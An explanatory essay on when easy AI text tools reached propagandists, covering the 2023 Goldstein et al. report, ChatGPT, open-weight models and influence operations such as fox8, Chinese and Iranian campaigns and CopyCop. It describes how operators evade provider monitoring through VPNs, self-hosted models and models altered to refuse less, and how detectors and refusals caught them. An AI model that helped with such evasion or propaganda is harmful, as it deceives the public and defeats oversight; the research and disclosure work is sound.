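# When easy-to-use AI text generation tools became widely available

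## What the 2023 report asked, and why access mattered

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, though its message may be true. The term "propagandist" covers anyone who runs one, whether they work for a state, a marketing firm that sells the service, or themselves. Operators at Russia's Internet Research Agency, for instance, posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists. These operations require a lot of writing because each invented person needs a stream of posts in a believable voice. Operators who save effort by pasting the same text into many accounts often expose the whole network.

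A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces new text. By 2022 the stronger models could write tweets and short news articles. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) examined what this might mean for propaganda. Its six authors came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI, the company behind the language model GPT-3. They based the report on a two-day workshop they held in October 2021 with 30 experts on AI, disinformation and policy, and on the research that followed. It came out in January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat program.

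The authors judged with high confidence that language models would be useful to propagandists. How far propagandists would adopt them was less clear, and depended on five open questions, which the authors called critical unknowns:

- which abilities useful for influence would emerge from ordinary, well-meant research;
- whether propagandists would do better with models built for the purpose than with general ones;
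- whether states, firms and others would invest heavily in language models, which would give propagandists more chances to obtain or steal one;
- whether governments or industries would establish norms against using models for propaganda;
- and, in the authors' words, "When will easy-to-use tools to generate text become publicly available?"

Only the last of the five questions begins with "when". The 2023 report assumed that such tools would come and left the date open, so this is the only one of the five that can largely be answered with a date.

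### Why nominal access was not enough

In 2022, outsiders could use a language model in two main ways. Some companies sold access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers, usually at a price based on the amount of text. The provider can monitor those requests and cut a customer off. Other developers released open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it where the developer cannot monitor it. Goldstein and colleagues called these models "fully public" and rated several as moderately capable. The most capable models were available only through APIs or were not available outside the organisations that had trained them.

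Neither route helped a propagandist much if they did not know how to use the model. The report gives the example of a person who types "What is 15 times 37?" and expects the answer 555. A plain language model only continues text, and a second arithmetic question is as plausible a continuation as the answer, since the text could be a school exam. Users got around this through prompt engineering, which means trying different wordings until one works. The report said that applying GPT-3 to propaganda took "fiddling with the exact inputs".

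Under the heading "Greater Accessibility from Unregulated Tooling", they argued that easy tools would remove this obstacle for two groups. Existing propagandists, who know their audiences but not machine learning, could start to rely on language models. Firms and private individuals who had stayed out of propaganda might take it up because it had become cheaper. An established operation already pays its writers and can presumably pay for software, so a paid tool that is easy to use would serve it well, but a newcomer with no budget is more likely to need a free one.

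Ease of use also affected how well providers could prevent misuse. An API provider can vet customers, cap the number of outputs or ban certain requests, but Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that such limits work only while no public model is as effective and as easy to use. OpenAI, in its own summary of the report, expected propagandists to move towards open-source alternatives if companies restricted the best models. Those restrictions still have some effect if a downloadable model takes an engineer to run, but very little once anybody can run an equally good one.

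### The fake-face precedent

The authors' evidence for this came from pictures. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a kind of AI system that can produce photorealistic faces of people who do not exist. The technique dates from 2014, and The Daily Dot's *New website will endlessly generate fake faces thanks to AI* reported that it at first required advanced hardware and specific knowledge. That changed in February 2019, when Phillip Wang, a software engineer, built a simple web page called This Person Does Not Exist using StyleGAN, a face generator that the chip company Nvidia had just released. PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don’t Exist* (2019) reported that he paid for the page himself to raise public awareness of the technology. Visitors saw one face and could refresh the page to see another, without installing or typing anything.

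Such faces turned up in a large propaganda network within the year. In December 2019, DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, and the network-analysis firm Graphika described a set of Facebook accounts and groups connected to The Beauty of Life, an organisation that Facebook had linked to the Epoch Media Group. Dozens of the fake accounts had AI-generated profile pictures. This was the first large-scale use of such pictures that the researchers knew of.

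By 2022 the practice was common. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) wrote in *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* that more than two-thirds of the networks disrupted that year by Meta, Facebook's parent company, included accounts with probable GAN faces. These faces were attractive because an investigator can trace a stolen photograph with a reverse-image search, but a newly generated face has no original to find. By then, several websites offered such faces free or for a small fee, as Bond (2022) noted in *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations*.

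Goldstein and colleagues thought it "quite possible" that without these websites propagandists would not have used AI faces, or would have used them less. The dates fit that claim but cannot prove it, because AI faces became easier to get and better in quality at the same time. Wang described StyleGAN as the state of the art, and nobody knows how many operators would have run it themselves. Meta's two-thirds figure also covers only the networks that Meta caught. Ben Nimmo, who led the company's threat intelligence, told Bond that investigators learn to spot the faces after looking at 200 or 300 of them, and then treat them as a reason to examine an account. If so, networks with GAN faces may be over-represented among those caught, although Meta bases its takedowns on how accounts behave, which is also why the faces did not help anyone evade enforcement. The precedent is decent evidence that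 easy tools spread quickly among propagandists, but it is not evidence that the tools make propaganda effective.

The example of Wang's page applies only partly to text. A fake account needs one profile picture, and almost any face will do, so the page could work without instructions from its visitors. The account also needs many posts, which have to suit its audience, language and the day's news. Somebody has to tell a text tool what to write, so its ease of use depends on how well the model follows instructions as well as on the web page. Somebody also has to read the output, since only some of it will be fit to post, and the report gives a simple formula for the cost of that review.

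Even for pictures, the one-click method did not meet more specific needs. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory found operators who wanted more than a head, so they edited a generated face onto a photograph of a model's body and placed the result against an unrelated background. This required image-editing skills and finding suitable images to combine.

Generated posts could avoid the repetition that gives away copied sentences, just as GAN faces avoid the repetition that gives away stolen photographs. But the analogy probably understates the usefulness of generated text in one respect. Writing posts takes far more work than finding a profile picture, so a tool that wrote well would save a propagandist much more work than GAN faces could.

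### A test for later tools

In a table on the state of the technology in 2022, Goldstein and colleagues wrote, "No free online tools to generate arbitrary state-of-the-art text at scale". Beside it, they described a possible change in which someone puts a leading model online with an easy interface, free for anyone to use. This second entry mentions ease of use but not scale, which appears only in the first. Neither contains the word "unregulated", which is in the heading of their argument about access. They seem to have used it loosely for tools that anyone can use, though an easy-to-use tool can still be supervised.

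The wording therefore contains at least six thresholds, and a tool can cross them on different dates. GPT-3 had crossed some of them well before ChatGPT was released.

| Threshold | A tool crosses it when | GPT-3 in mid-2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | anyone can sign up for it or download it | in supported countries |
| Free | using it costs nothing | for a trial period |
| Easy | a person without machine-learning skill gets usable text | in part |
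| State of the art | it matches the best models | among models open to outsiders |
| At scale | it can supply thousands of posts | for paying customers |
| Unregulated | nobody monitors or restricts its use | no |

OpenAI had offered GPT-3 through an API since 2020, at first with a waiting list. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the list for developers in supported countries. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported that these did not include Cuba, Iran or Russia. The exclusion was well targeted, since Nimmo and Agranovich counted the most networks from Russia (34) and Iran (29) between 2017 and 2022. But political actors could get around it by using outside firms. Goldstein and colleagues observed that they were increasingly hiring such firms, and that a marketing firm with legitimate uses for a model would probably get access.

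OpenAI had strict written rules for people who got access. It reviewed applications before they went live, monitored for misuse, and prohibited spam, disinformation and any content meant to influence the political process, including honest campaign leaflets. But the company had loosened its checks on new users. It originally asked them to state what they wanted the model for, and later replaced this with a faster, more automated sign-up.

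Whether GPT-3 was "state of the art" depends on which models it is compared with. It was among the strongest models that outsiders could use, but by the authors' figures Google had used about eight times as much computation to train PaLM, which it kept private.

Ease of use is the hardest threshold to put a date on. In June 2022, the programmer Simon Willison explained in *How to use the GPT-3 language model* that people could try GPT-3 without writing code. The API came with the Playground, a web page with a text box and a button, which Willison (2022) called "incredibly easy to use". To sign up, users needed only an email address, a phone number and a supported location. New users received $18 of credit, valid for three months. Each request cost single-digit cents, so the credit covered about 200 to 1,800 requests, which was plenty for experiments but rather little for keeping a large network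 of accounts supplied with text.

Yet when Willison polled people on Twitter about whether they had tried GPT-3, by far the most common answer was that they did not know how. He attributed much of this to marketing, because OpenAI presented the product as an API, which sounded like something for programmers. He also found that results depended on the prompt, and that it was almost impossible to work out why one wording worked and another didn't. So the easy-to-use page was available for months while many potential users thought it was not for them, and those who tried it still had to learn how to write prompts. The 2023 report's conclusion about 2022 is sound, but more because of cost, supervision and prompting than because there was no simple page to type into.

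Goldstein and colleagues do not mention ChatGPT in the report. Their survey covers the models available as of September 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched on 30 November. They were still editing after the launch, since a footnote cites Bond's article on fake faces, which appeared on 15 December. The most likely explanation is that adding a footnote to a nearly finished text is much less work than revising its account of the technology.

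Journalists immediately connected the report with ChatGPT. CyberScoop's *Researchers*, a news story from the day of publication, opened with the chatbot. It also reported that there was no evidence so far of language models in influence operations, and quoted Goldstein's warning against "threat inflation", because a model could be useful to propagandists without their operations having a big effect. The lack of known cases is a weak baseline, because the authors doubted that anyone could reliably identify a short post as machine-written.

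## ChatGPT: a free chat tool for anyone

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web as a free "research preview". People signed up with an email address and a phone number, typed a request in ordinary language and read the answer. OpenAI had trained the model behind it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This was a bigger change than the web page, which was hardly simpler than the Playground that GPT-3's users already had.

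### How a model learns to follow instructions

A plain language model is trained to predict the next token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. It isn't trained to treat a question as a request, so it may follow "What is 15 times 37?" with another exam question. This could happen even though the models of 2022 could multiply three-digit numbers without any special training, as Goldstein and colleagues noted.

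Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It has three steps.

First, people show the model what a good answer looks like. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model on their answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. A contractor would answer the arithmetic question with "555". The model still learns by predicting the next token, but an answer always follows the question in this training data, so an answer becomes the most likely continuation.

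Second, people compare answers, which is quicker than writing them. The model produces between four and nine answers to one prompt, and a contractor ranks them. A second network, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that agrees with these rankings. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

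If "555" scores two points higher than another exam question, the estimate is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these estimates fit the choices people made.

Third, the language model generates answers to new prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the version from the first step, because otherwise it could start producing strange text that happens to score well.

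This training could make a model easier to use without making it bigger. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

OpenAI had made instruction-trained models the default in its API in January 2022, before ChatGPT, but Willison still found prompting a dark art that summer. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added training on conversations in which its trainers wrote both sides. Someone who got a stiff, overlong tweet could now reply "shorter, and angrier" instead of guessing at a better prompt. That suits a propagandist who knows the audience and can tell when a post sounds wrong, but knows nothing about prompt engineering.

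OpenAI also trained the model to decline some requests. The model's refusals often contained the words "as an AI language model", which later helped researchers find a botnet.

### Who could use it, and on what terms

The best-known early figure for ChatGPT's use, 100 million monthly users in January 2023, is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS. They used web-traffic data from the firm Similarweb, and Reuters reported the estimate in early February. OpenAI's later figures count weekly users. A monthly count includes people who visit only once in the month, so the first figure below is not directly comparable with the rest.

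- January 2023: 100 million a month, the UBS estimate.
- February 2025: 400 million a week, according to Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer.
- October 2025: 800 million a week, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced at the company's developer conference.
- Late February 2026: 900 million a week, as CTV News reported.
- Early November 2026: 1.2 billion a week, according to Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product.

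Fry gave the last figure to Alex Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion "in just the last two months". Altman had already announced 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September, according to *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (Rocha, 2026). Either the growth came earlier than Fry implied or he was repeating a five-week-old figure. Another figure, one billion active users at the end of July 2026, covers all of OpenAI's products, not only ChatGPT.

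ChatGPT was public, free and easy to use from its release on 30 November 2022. That date answers the 2023 report's question if the question is taken exactly as worded.

The report's table set a higher bar, and ChatGPT did not clear all of it. OpenAI had already trained a stronger model, GPT-4, which it released in March 2023 to paying subscribers. Free users got one of its leading models only in May 2024, with a cap on messages. Scale was a problem too. One person can copy a good many posts out of a chat window in a day, but supplying thousands of accounts calls for software that sends the requests itself.

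OpenAI also supervises ChatGPT by setting rules for its use, looking for abuse and closing accounts. On 1 April 2024 it began letting people use ChatGPT without an account, which made the tool even easier to use. OpenAI could not stop abuse by these users by closing accounts, but it blocked more kinds of request for them.

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, but this has been a weak barrier because operators in both countries got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI could still see how they used ChatGPT, and most of what is known about propagandists' use of it comes from those observations.

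### A botnet that posted its own refusals

The best early case came from outside the company, in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) by Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University. They searched Twitter for posts containing "as an AI language model". Many hits were from ordinary people sharing something ChatGPT had written. Others came from accounts that behaved alike and promoted the same three websites, including fox8.news. They traced 1,140 accounts and named the network fox8.

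The accounts posted machine-written text alongside stolen pictures, and they replied to and retweeted one another. Much of their output concerned cryptocurrency, so fox8 looks more like a scheme to bring visitors to dubious sites than a political campaign, though the technique would work for either. When Yang and Menczer tried software meant to recognise bots or machine-written text, it could not reliably tell these accounts from human ones.

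They found the network because its operators had not removed the model's refusals from the posts. Nobody seems to have read the posts before they went out, which also suggests that software was sending requests to a model, rather than a person typing into the free web page. The case is therefore weaker evidence about ChatGPT as a free tool than it first appears. It is better evidence of how easily such accounts can avoid detection, since filtering out a single phrase would have hidden all 1,140 of them from this search.

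### What operators asked for

OpenAI's first report on the subject, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), described five operations the company had acted against over three months: two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. The operations had used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, fix simple code, and translate and proofread text.

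Ben Nimmo, formerly of Meta, had by then joined OpenAI as an investigator. He said that none of the operations had completely replaced human writers with AI, and that they were "mixing the two", according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024).

Some of the work never reached the public. A Russian network used OpenAI's tools to debug a program that posted automatically on the messaging app Telegram, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. A Chinese operation that OpenAI called Sneer Review wrote posts and then replied to them, to make it look as if people were joining in. Its operators also had ChatGPT draft a performance review describing how they had set up the operation (KPBS, 2025). OpenAI found that the accounts' activity closely matched the review.

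OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described the same thing on a larger scale, in two clusters of accounts that were both probably in China. The first posed as Americans and complained that data centres were pushing up household electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT for comments, comic strips, edited images, code to automate logins and help tidying spreadsheets. They also uploaded work reports on how they planned to build believable Facebook personas, keep backup accounts and avoid detection.

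The second cluster produced cartoons and short comments against American tariffs and technology policy, often requesting the comments in bulk with a character limit. One of its users called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

OpenAI's controls stopped some of this. Its models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident whom the first cluster was trying to harass. When the second cluster asked for a design for a system to monitor online opinion, it got about 500 words of general advice on storing data and nothing on how to collect it. The controls didn't stop the complaints about electricity prices, and it's hard to see how a filter could have. Plenty of Americans make the same complaint sincerely, and the posts linked to real news stories. They were an influence operation because of who was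 posting them, which can't be determined from the text.

### What reached an audience

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined the company. The scale has six categories and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. OpenAI rated none of the five operations in the May 2024 report higher than Category Two. It rated the June 2026 activity Category One, meaning the activity stayed on one platform and did not break out. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no engagement.

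A Russian campaign did somewhat better. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" and says it is based in Israel. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category Three, for activity on several platforms with some signs of a genuine audience, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

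The two operations that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 are more informative because each combined ChatGPT with an older way of reaching people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) gives the details.

The Russian operation ran a front called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a think tank on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. It recruited local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for and did their research in good faith. Much of what the centre published seems to have been their own work. The operators used ChatGPT for other things, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, though some of the activity seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.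 Some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

In their 2023 report, Goldstein and colleagues noted that operators linked to the Internet Research Agency had once hired unwitting freelance journalists, who exposed the operation when they began to look into their employers. They suggested that language models would make it unnecessary to take such risks. This Russian operation had ChatGPT and still hired unwitting people, plausibly because a think tank needs staff whom outsiders can meet and telephone, as well as text.

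The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names, published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Each journalist averaged roughly one article a month, which a freelancer could manage without help. The operators mostly wrote their prompts in Persian and used ChatGPT to improve long articles and prepare pitches to editors, seemingly more to get better English than to produce more articles.

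They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. The articles had a larger potential audience, since one of the outlets that ran them had nearly two million Facebook followers, but it is unknown how many people the articles reached.

### Was text ever the bottleneck?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier predicted results like these in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They argued that fears about generative AI rest on the idea that it will produce more misinformation, of better quality and better tailored to each reader. On quantity, they answered that the internet already holds far more misinformation than anybody reads. The few people who consume a lot of it seek it out and find it easily, so adding more does little if demand stays the same. On quality,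 propagandists could already make convincing fakes and often didn't bother. On tailoring, they cited research that finds only modest effects from targeted political messages.

The 2023 report contains some support for this. It cites a finding that 1% of Twitter users saw 80% of the fake news on the platform around the 2016 American election. It also says that a propagandist needs more than a model, including a way to distribute the text and an audience open to it. Nimmo made the same point in 2024, when he called distribution the main challenge and said that AI did not solve it.

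One possible reply is that machine-written propaganda persuades people. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) tested this with more than 8,000 Americans. Of those who read nothing on the topic, 24% agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 47% of those who read an article from a real covert campaign and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. This is good evidence that a model can replace a paid writer, but it doesn't answer the objection about demand. Simon, Altay and Mercier think it is hard to get people to read such articles, and in this experiment the participants were given them.

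Another reply is that AI will also take over distribution. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues argued in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that groups of AI agents could maintain lasting identities, infiltrate online communities and adapt to the responses they get. If so, the distinction between writing posts and spreading them would matter much less. The operations OpenAI has described fall far short of this. The closest example is the June 2026 case, which included a request for code to log in and manage interactions across platforms, but those accounts found almost no audience.

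A third reply, and to my mind the best supported, is that some kinds of text help to buy distribution.

An editor who would ignore a clumsy pitch may accept a fluent one, and the article then reaches the outlet's readers. The Iranian case is close to a controlled comparison because the same operators used the same tool to write both comments and articles. The comments went almost unnoticed, while outlets with established audiences published the articles. The forged documents in the Russian case also spread further than bulk comments usually do, although nobody knows whether the operators could have written them just as well themselves.

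The objection holds up well for short posts produced in bulk. From the Chinese networks of 2024 to the clusters of June 2026, operators could produce as many comments as they wanted but had hardly any readers. The objection is weaker for writing that has to get past an editor or pass as a genuine document, particularly in a foreign language. It also concerns effects, whereas the 2023 report's question was about adoption. Propagandists can adopt a tool to save on wages even if it brings them no new readers, and at least one propaganda site published considerably more after it started using a language model. OpenAI concluded that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier.

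### What a provider can see

Nearly all of these cases come from the company that sells the tool, which reports only what it detects and chooses to publish. Goldstein warned against reading too much into the May 2024 report, in comments to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. Careless operators are easier to catch and may be worse at finding an audience, so the published cases could understate what skilled operators achieve. The reports also give no estimate of how many operations went unnoticed among hundreds of millions of users.

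OpenAI also benefits if misuse of its product looks harmless. But in June 2026 it was writing about foreign attacks on itself and on the data centres its business depends on, so it would have gained more from making the threat look large. It still reported almost no engagement, which makes the finding more believable.

Within these limits, a provider can see things that nobody else can. In February 2025, OpenAI reported on a Chinese operation that posted short comments on X and placed long articles on Latin American news sites. Nimmo said his team could not have connected the comments to the articles without seeing how the operators used AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

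OpenAI loses sight of operators when they leave its service, though another company may still detect them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation exposed by its competitor Anthropic to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had closed the year before. OpenAI could not say why the operators of June 2026 had chosen American models, when the Chinese strategy for "cyber special operations" that it had described in February emphasised Chinese open-weight models run on the operators' own machines.

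## Open-weight chat models: tools without a supervisor

An operator who leaves ChatGPT can download a model instead. This was already possible in 2022. Goldstein and colleagues listed twelve leading models as of that September, and anyone could download three of them:

- GPT-NeoX, an English model with 20 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI;
- YaLM, a Russian model with 100 billion parameters from the technology company Yandex;
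- BLOOM, a multilingual model with 175 billion parameters from the BigScience project.

BLOOM's training used about twice as much computation as GPT-3's, so a lack of scale alone did not keep propagandists away from it. A bigger problem was that its parameters took up about 350 GB, more than four of the largest data-centre chips of the time could hold. Models like BLOOM were also plain language models, which needed careful prompting.

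People with the right skills could train and use downloadable models themselves. In 2022, a researcher trained one on posts from the forum 4chan, then used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there.

### From a leak to an installer

The 2023 report warned that the gap between public and private models might soon shrink if more developers released their models or if one leaked, and both had happened by July.

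On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size. Meta supplied the parameters only to researchers who applied for them, but about a week later somebody posted a download link on 4chan.

LLaMA was a plain language model too. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that followed instructions. They used the first of OpenAI's three training steps, in which a model learns from example answers, but they had one of OpenAI's models write the 52,000 examples. Generating the examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. When five of the researchers compared answers without knowing which model had written them, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times.

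That test was small, and the people who ran it had built one of the two models. The price matters more, because two months earlier Goldstein and colleagues had written that most individuals might be unable to adapt a public model to a task, though states, firms and the wealthy could. Alpaca also showed that a model whose use was supervised could help train one whose use was not.

Installation got easier over the same months. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that ran LLaMA on a laptop, although users had to type commands. That spring Nomic AI gave its program GPT4All an ordinary installer and a chat window. By the summer, people could also download and start a model with a few clicks in LM Studio or a single command in Ollama.

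On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including businesses. The release included official chat versions trained on human feedback. Its terms forbade using it for disinformation, but Meta cannot see what a downloaded model writes.

July 2023 is therefore a reasonable date for when this second route became available. A Llama 2 chat model in a desktop program was public, easy to use, unsupervised and free to anyone with a suitable computer. At 50 tokens a second, one machine could write 86,400 posts of 50 tokens each in a day.

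But it was not state of the art. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined several benchmarks into one score and gave the largest Llama 2 model 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the kind of model free ChatGPT users had at the time. Open models closed that gap in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version, with 405 billion parameters, is far too big for a home computer.

### How a model fits on a home computer

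Each parameter is a number that developers usually store in 16 bits, which can represent 65,536 different values. Compressing it to four bits, called quantization, leaves only 16 possible values. The software splits the parameters into small blocks, records a scale for each block and rounds every parameter to the nearest of 16 levels on that scale. The model's answers usually get only slightly worse, because each one depends on sums over many parameters and the rounding errors largely cancel out.

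Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, calculated what this makes possible on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A compressed parameter takes 0.54 bytes on average. A model with 27 billion parameters then needs:

- 14.6 GB for the parameters;
- 7.1 GB for keeping track of a text of up to about 6,000 words;
- 2.1 GB for other software.

The total is 23.8 GB, so the model barely fits. Without compression, the parameters alone would need 54 GB. The newer RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500 when Epoch did the calculation in 2025, can hold about 40 billion parameters.

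Epoch then compared the best models that fit on such a card with the best models of any kind, using data up to August 2025. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured how many months apart the lines were. The small models were six to seven months behind on two exam-style tests and on an index that includes both. They were twelve months behind on LM Arena, a site where people pick the one they prefer of two anonymous answers.

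The twelve-month figure is more relevant to propaganda because it is based on how much people like an answer, not on whether the answer solves a science problem. In Epoch's data, Google's Gemma 2, which fits on the older card, scored 1,286 on LM Arena, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,275. Gemma 2 came out in June 2024, so by then one gaming card could produce text that people liked about as much as that of the best paid model a year earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

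### The lag in 2026

The strongest open-weight models are much larger than this and come mostly from China, where the main developers are Moonshot (with its Kimi models), DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. American companies release some too. OpenAI published two in August 2025, the smaller of which fits on a gaming graphics card. OpenAI closes propagandists' ChatGPT accounts, but it has no such control over people who download these models.

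Epoch AI also measured how far the best open-weight models of any size lag behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in its earlier measurement, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

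The test is generous to open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

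Epoch said the true gap may be larger because closed labs do not always release their best models, and because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot practise on. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. It also noted that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty setups can lower the scores and exaggerate the gap.

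Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Epoch's measurement ended. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking, and that Moonshot planned to release the parameters on 27 July. The headline overstates the case. The newsletter Interconnects called K3 a true frontier model but still estimated a gap of perhaps three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating.

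### Do access limits still work?

According to the 2023 report, access limits work only while public models are less effective or harder to use than restricted ones. Desktop programs have largely removed the difference in ease of use. If "effective" means equal to the best model available, the condition still holds, because public models are a few months behind.

A propagandist doesn't need the best model to write a short post, though. The 2023 report added that limits would probably be less effective if public models were "sufficient for propagandists". It also suggested that better models might bring diminishing returns, since machines could already write convincing tweets. In Goldstein's persuasion experiment, GPT-3, a model from 2020, did almost as well as real propaganda. Models that run on one gaming card are now well ahead of GPT-3, so public models probably became sufficient for posts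 and short articles in 2023 or 2024. This is an inference from general benchmarks and one experiment with GPT-3, since nobody seems to have directly compared small open models with ChatGPT on propaganda.

Access limits still have some effect, although they can no longer keep a determined operator from producing posts in bulk. Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators were still using ChatGPT in 2026, at the risk of losing their accounts, when they could have downloaded a model. Some may find ChatGPT more convenient, and others may want better English. The researcher Micah Musser has also estimated that monitoring can impose a cost on propagandists even when good public models exist.

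The largest open models need a server, so many people use them through a hosting company rather than running the models themselves. The host could watch for misuse as OpenAI does, but some hosts promise to keep no data, which is why testers who want to keep their questions secret choose them.

### CopyCop

The best-documented operation of this kind is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites also known as Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concluded that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The US Treasury and the Washington Post have said the GRU helped pay for his AI servers.

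Recorded Future, a security company, judged it "very likely" that the network ran its own models and did not depend on commercial APIs. It had four main pieces of evidence:

- Some articles contained remarks that the model had addressed to its operator. One from February 2025 said that its knowledge ended in January 2023.
- In January 2025, Dougan complained at a public discussion in Moscow that Western models were biased. He mentioned an altered version of Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on.
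- In March 2025, a web domain linked to him showed a login page for Open WebUI, a chat page for models that people run themselves.
- In a French television interview that June, he said that he did not use commercial services, and a script on his screen included a command to restart Ollama.

The login page and the script support what Dougan said, though he may have been boasting. The evidence about which model he used is weaker. Recorded Future's best guess was one of two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, that other people had altered to refuse less. It chose those two partly because they were the most downloaded. Meta gives the model's cutoff as March 2023, not January, although the cutoff a model gives for itself is often wrong.

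If the guess is right, an operation that received money from military intelligence was using a model whose compressed parameters take up little more than 4 GB, which many laptops could hold. That would support the view that propagandists can manage without the best models. But Recorded Future thought that altering the model had probably made it worse at following instructions, and the network kept publishing the model's stray remarks, the same mistake that exposed the fox8 botnet.

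The network set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. At least 141 posed as French news outlets and 94 targeted Germany's federal election. It also began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Most of the machine-written text was filler, rewritten from real news articles to make each site look established. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own false stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 carried only rewritten news.

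Recorded Future measured reach with the Breakout Scale and published no view counts. It rated CopyCop's stories as routinely reaching categories three and four, and as having previously reached five. A story reaches category four when mainstream media pick it up and category five when celebrities spread it. These ratings are well above those of most operations OpenAI has caught, but they give little indication of how much the model contributed. The stories that spread were mainly fake interviews, forged documents and manipulated videos, which pro-Russian influencers shared with their followers. Recorded Future (2024) had already judged in June 2024 that the rewritten articles were less likely to affect the American election than these targeted stories.

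The two kinds of content overlapped somewhat. In June 2025 one site published an "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine that ended with the model's notes on how it had rewritten the text. Two other Russian networks repeated the story anyway.

### No provider's log

According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI could read the requests behind the two campaigns it disclosed in October 2026, which it rated 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity. Operators who run a model on their own machines leave no record of their requests with a provider.

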